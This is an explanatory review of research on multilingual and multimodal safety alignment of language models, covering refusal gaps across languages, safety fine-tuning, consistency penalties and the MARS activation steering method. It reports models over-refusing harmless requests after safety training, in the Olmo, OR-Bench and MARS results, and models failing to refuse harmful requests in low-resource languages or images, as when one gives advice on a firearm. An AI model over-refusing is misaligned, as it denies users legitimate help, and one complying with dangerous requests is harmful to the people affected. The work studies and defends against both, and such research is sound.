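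Even when a model shares concepts across languages, it can mishandle a request early in processing. The tokenizer often broke Arabic words into small fragments, although it had learned from equal amounts of text in each language. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words before they could do much with their meaning. The models tested were tiny by current standards, but a one-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern across its layers.

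Researchers disagree about whether the shared concepts are English ones, and the answer probably depends on the training text. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that models trained mostly on English represent words that carry meaning in an English-centred space. According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), English dominates the middle-to-upper layers of LLaMA2 even when the question is in Chinese, while the same layers of BLOOM contain a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) suggests that the common medium may be concepts rather than English words themselves.

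Shared concepts needn't be neutral either. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and compared where they placed English concepts, such as "wedding dress", relative to contrasts in meaning. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different random starting points differed from one another. A second language therefore changes a model's English concepts, but it is unknown whether the change is large enough to affect a moral verdict.

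### From understanding to refusal

A model that understands a dangerous request must still decline it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) cites evidence that one pattern of change in a model's activations, called a direction, controls refusal in every language. If that's right, languages may differ mainly in how strongly a request triggers this pattern.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured something close to this. They took 100 dangerous requests, each with a safe and an unsafe reply, and compared how probable the model found the two replies:

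G = (log-probability of the safe reply ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the unsafe reply ÷ its length).

The table gives the average gap G for Llama 3.1 8B, and how often the model failed to refuse properly.

| Language | Gap G | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% |

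In English, a typical token of the safe reply was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one (e to the power 1.58). In Bengali, the two were almost equally probable. The last column overstates the danger because the researchers also counted irrelevant replies as failures. For example, Qwen2.5 failed 98 percent of the time in Swahili, where it often wrote text unrelated to the question.

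Models can also fail to refuse when the danger is in a picture. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests whose words seem harmless without the picture. MMALIGNER also found large drops in refusals on such requests. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3 percent of the time when the danger was in the words and 53.3 percent when it was in the picture. The researchers read 200 of its failures and found that the model ignored the risky part of the picture in 37 percent of them and responded to it without raising any safety concern in the other 63 percent. For instance, when asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", it recognised a firearm but still gave general advice.

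Xiao and colleagues then identified the layers that most influenced refusal, and measured how much attention these layers gave to signs of danger. Harmful words received 16.2 percent of the attention to the text, while harmful parts of a picture received 3.0 percent of the attention to the picture. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that attended to everything equally would still give 8 percent to one harmful word in a 12-token sentence and 3 percent to an object that filled 8 of a picture's 256 patches.

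Their next experiment is more convincing. They took the average difference in activations between harmful texts that the model refused and risky picture requests that it answered, then added it to the activations for the picture requests. The model's tendency to refuse rose sharply. So the model already had the ability to refuse, but the pictures weren't triggering it.

### Safety examples in more languages

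The most direct remedy is to train on safety examples in many languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a set of these examples in 44 languages. They turned English requests into templates with blanks, translated them, and filled the blanks with dangerous, harmless or local terms. Each language therefore has harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same phrasing, so a model can't do well by reacting to the phrasing alone.

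They trained models in two stages, first on examples of good replies and then on pairs of the model's own replies, one better than the other. The table shows results before and after both stages on separate test requests in up to 60 languages, along with scores on a school mathematics test.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Refusals of harmless requests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
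| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Protection improved in every model, and the gains were nearly as large in languages that the training left out. But every model's mathematics score fell by 7 to 16 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data they mixed in caused the drop. If so, a developer with better data could avoid some of it. Olmo also began refusing a fifth of the requests labeled harmless. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65 percent of the labels.

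Llama's over-refusal rose only slightly on one test of harmless requests, but on another, OR-Bench, its refusals rose from 4.6 to 24.8 percent. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the requests in OR-Bench are actually harmful, so part of this rise may be an improvement too.

More training examples don't always make a model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training models to copy a teacher model's refusals made them less safe. The trained models amplified the teacher's weaknesses and lost some of what they had learned before. Removing borderline examples reduced the damage, and in some cases reversed it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports better results from using a model as its own teacher. Training in four languages also improved safety in six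 others, without a loss in general knowledge or reasoning.

### Copying the margin from a strong language

Zhao and colleagues' method, MPO, uses the gap G as a target. For each dangerous request, it trains the model to minimise

(β × G in the target language − G in English)² + (change in the English activations)².

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a scaling factor. If β is 1 and the gaps are 0.04 in Bengali and 1.58 in English, training widens the Bengali gap toward 1.58. The second term discourages changes to how the model processes English.

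The researchers trained the model on only 100 requests in each of seven languages. On a separate test in six languages, Llama's average failure rate fell from 31.9 to about 6 percent. DPO, a standard method, lowered it to 14.7 percent with the same data. Failures in Bengali fell from 49.5 to 12.4 percent. Scores for general knowledge and conversation barely changed, and scores for mathematics in languages other than English improved. But none of these tests measures over-refusal, and the training requests were all about safety risks, so a model that had learned to refuse anything alarming could have scored just as well.

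The results depend heavily on the reference language. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali instead of English as the reference, the average failure rate rose to 58.2 percent, and the failure rate in English rose from 14.6 to 35.6 percent. With Arabic, Llama's second-safest language in the earlier comparison, the average fell only to 17.0 percent. For Qwen2.5, Chinese was a better reference than English.

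So a developer should find out which language a model is safest in before making its behaviour in other languages match. In the Stanford tests, Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali, so making its Bengali behaviour match its English behaviour would nearly double its failures in Bengali.

Even if a model is safest on average in the reference language, its judgments in that language will be wrong about some requests. One example is the ethnic nickname that outsiders mistake for the name of a vegetable. A request for a rhyme about it looks harmless in English translation, so a model trained to copy its English judgments would learn to write the rhyme. Speakers of the smaller language would then lose protection that depends on the model judging the request in their language.

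### Penalising disagreement

Another approach penalises disagreement between languages directly. In a simple version, a developer trains the model to minimise

L = L_task + λ × KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t(x)) ).

L_task measures how badly the model does its ordinary work. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers y to a request x differ from its answers to the translation t(x), once both are in a common form. The number λ sets how much this difference counts. If the model refuses a request 90 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Chinese, the divergence is

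0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The difference in refusal rates between two languages is zero whether the model refuses 90 percent of the time in both or 10 percent of the time in both.

Liu and colleagues train a model toward a specific compromise between languages. For a yes-or-no verdict with perfect translation, the compromise amounts to multiplying odds:

new odds in Chinese = old odds in Chinese × (old odds in English)^β.

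The same rule applies to English, with its own β. If both values of β are 1 and the model refuses a request 90 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Chinese, both rates become 93 percent. But if the request is dangerous and the model refuses it only 10 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Chinese, both rates become 14 percent. The Chinese rate falls that far because the model was confidently wrong in English. With a β of 2 for Chinese and ½ for English, which favours English, the rates would be 2 percent in Chinese and 12 percent in English.

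The method works well on general-knowledge questions. It raised Qwen2.5 14B's consistency score by 10.6 points and its accuracy by 4.0 points in English and 9.6 in other languages. For Aya Expanse 8B, consistency rose by 5.3 points but accuracy by only 0.5. Liu and colleagues used questions with fixed answers, so their results don't show how the method would affect refusals or advice about a family.

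A developer can make the model less dependent on English by pooling its answers across languages. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes two targets for reasoning problems, the model's English answers and its answers in all languages combined. If a model refuses 10 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in each of four other languages, the pooled rate is 50 percent, so a mistaken English rate does less damage than it would if English alone were the target. However, if the model recognises a slur in only one language, its answers in the other languages would outweigh the correct one.

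A consistency penalty has a different drawback where no answer is clearly right. Labat and colleagues found that some models' answers vary by language on whether children have a duty to look after sick parents. The penalty would replace this variation with a single answer, shaped most by the languages in which the model is most confident. Little is lost if the variation is accidental, but if some of it reflects what speakers want, they lose it without anyone having asked them.

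### Reasoning in one language

Li, Kang and De Bie's experiment suggested that the language a model reasons in affects its verdicts, so a developer could have the model always reason in the same language and translate only the final answer. The closest evidence comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which finds that translation and extra processing in English help smaller models and low-resource languages but do little for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It also finds that forcing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reply in the user's language can make it less safe.

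Working in English has its own risks. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) points out that translating a request into English can change or lose the part that makes it dangerous. A model that reasons in English about the original text skips the translation step but may still miss a local meaning. Lee and colleagues, who want models to reason within the user's culture, would also object to passing every moral question through English ideas. And a user who reads no English couldn't check the reasoning.

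### Correcting activations for pictures

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) presents MARS, a method for pictures that adjusts a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. MARS needs no harmful pictures. It first computes a refusal direction, d, from text by taking the model's average activations for harmful requests it refuses and subtracting the average for harmless requests it accepts.

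Simply strengthening this direction doesn't work, because almost any picture moves the activations toward refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4 percent of harmless pictures. D'Incà and colleagues therefore show the model randomly coloured images, which have no meaning, and subtract their average activations m from the activations h for the real picture:

score = (h − m) · d.

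Suppose that, before the subtraction, a coloured image scores 5 on average, a holiday photograph 4.5 and a picture of an assault 5.5. On these scores, all three seem to warrant refusal. After the subtraction, the holiday photograph scores −0.5 and the assault +0.5. MARS doesn't change the activations when the score is negative and pushes them along d when it is positive. The size of the push is the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, which keeps the activations close to ones the model normally produces. But it doesn't depend on how positive the score is, so a harmless picture that scores just above zero gets a full push.

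The table shows how often five models refused to caption pictures, and their scores on MMMU, a test of exam-style questions with images, before and after MARS.

| Model | Harmless pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 51.3 → 51.4 |
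| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 50.8 → 38.2 |

D'Incà and colleagues describe the side effect on Qwen3.5 as modest over-refusal, but the model lost a quarter of its MMMU score. Refusing to caption an unsafe picture isn't always right, since a blind user may want to know what a violent news photograph shows. MARS also increased refusals for harmful videos, from 28.8 to 88.2 percent for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7 to 11.9 percent for InternVL.

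Xiao and colleagues also correct activations, but they first adjust the direction so that it affects risky requests strongly and harmless ones as little as possible. On one test, this cut Qwen3-VL's unsafe replies from 46.7 to 19.8 percent. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2 to 69.9 percent, which a model couldn't achieve by refusing everything. Two of their other results are weaker evidence because the training examples came from the same collections as the test examples.

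### Losses that refusal counts miss

Safety training can also make answers worse without causing refusals. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with counterparts that lack the usual safeguards, using harmless questions that sound risky, in six languages. Another model picked the more helpful answer from each pair. They define a language's safety cost as how often it picked the counterpart's answer.

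For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the cost was higher in the other languages than in English. Outright refusals explained only part of this difference, because many of the losing answers complied but were less practical or less complete. For Qwen3, the cost was higher in English, at 57.4 percent, than in four other languages, where it averaged 47.9 percent. Yoon and colleagues think Qwen3's safeguards often fail to activate outside English.

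As a check, they trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. Leaving out ties, the copy trained on safety data lost 57.9 percent of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6 percent in other languages. This supports their way of measuring what safety training takes away, but it reproduces the exception and not the main finding. A loss rate below 50 percent may also mean that nothing was taken away, since two equally good models would each lose about half the time.

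### Fixing the verdict and freeing the manner

A penalty on whole answers discourages differences in politeness as well as differences in substance. A developer could apply it only to the decision v, such as whether the model refuses, helps, or helps with a warning:

L = L_task + λ × KL( p(v | x) ‖ p(v | t(x)) ).

If the model declines a request 95 percent of the time in both English and Japanese, the penalty is zero, even if the English refusals are blunt and the Japanese ones indirect. Someone still has to judge whether each reply is a refusal, and in the institutes' joint test, automatic graders did this worst in Japanese.

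There is some indirect evidence that training can separate a model's values from its manner. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the middle layers mostly handle shared meaning and the late layers handle the wording of a particular language. Replacing one language's late features with another's shifted the output toward the second language. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that adjusting a small set of neurons shared between languages extended English safety training to other languages and to pictures. Such a narrow change might leave much of a model's manner unchanged. Anthropic's results also suggest that values and manner can vary separately, because Claude is warmer in some languages than in others, while Fable 5.1 on claude.ai handled nearly all harmful requests safely across seven languages. But those findings come from different Claude models, and politeness is not the same thing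 as the choice of language.

The training data can undo the separation. Zhao and colleagues made their safe replies by having the model refuse in English and then translating the refusals with Google Translate. The Japanese translations keep the English style of refusing, so a model trained on them may learn to be blunt where a Japanese speaker would be indirect. Native speakers could write the refusals instead, and other native speakers could rate the model's politeness before and after training.

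For the daughter's letter, a developer would also have to separate the language from the facts. The developer could write four versions of the request, pairing each language (English or Chinese) with each location of the father's hospital (Auckland or Nanjing). The penalty would apply to differences between the two languages when the hospital is the same, but not to differences between the two hospitals. This would train the model to ignore the language without training it to ignore where the father is.
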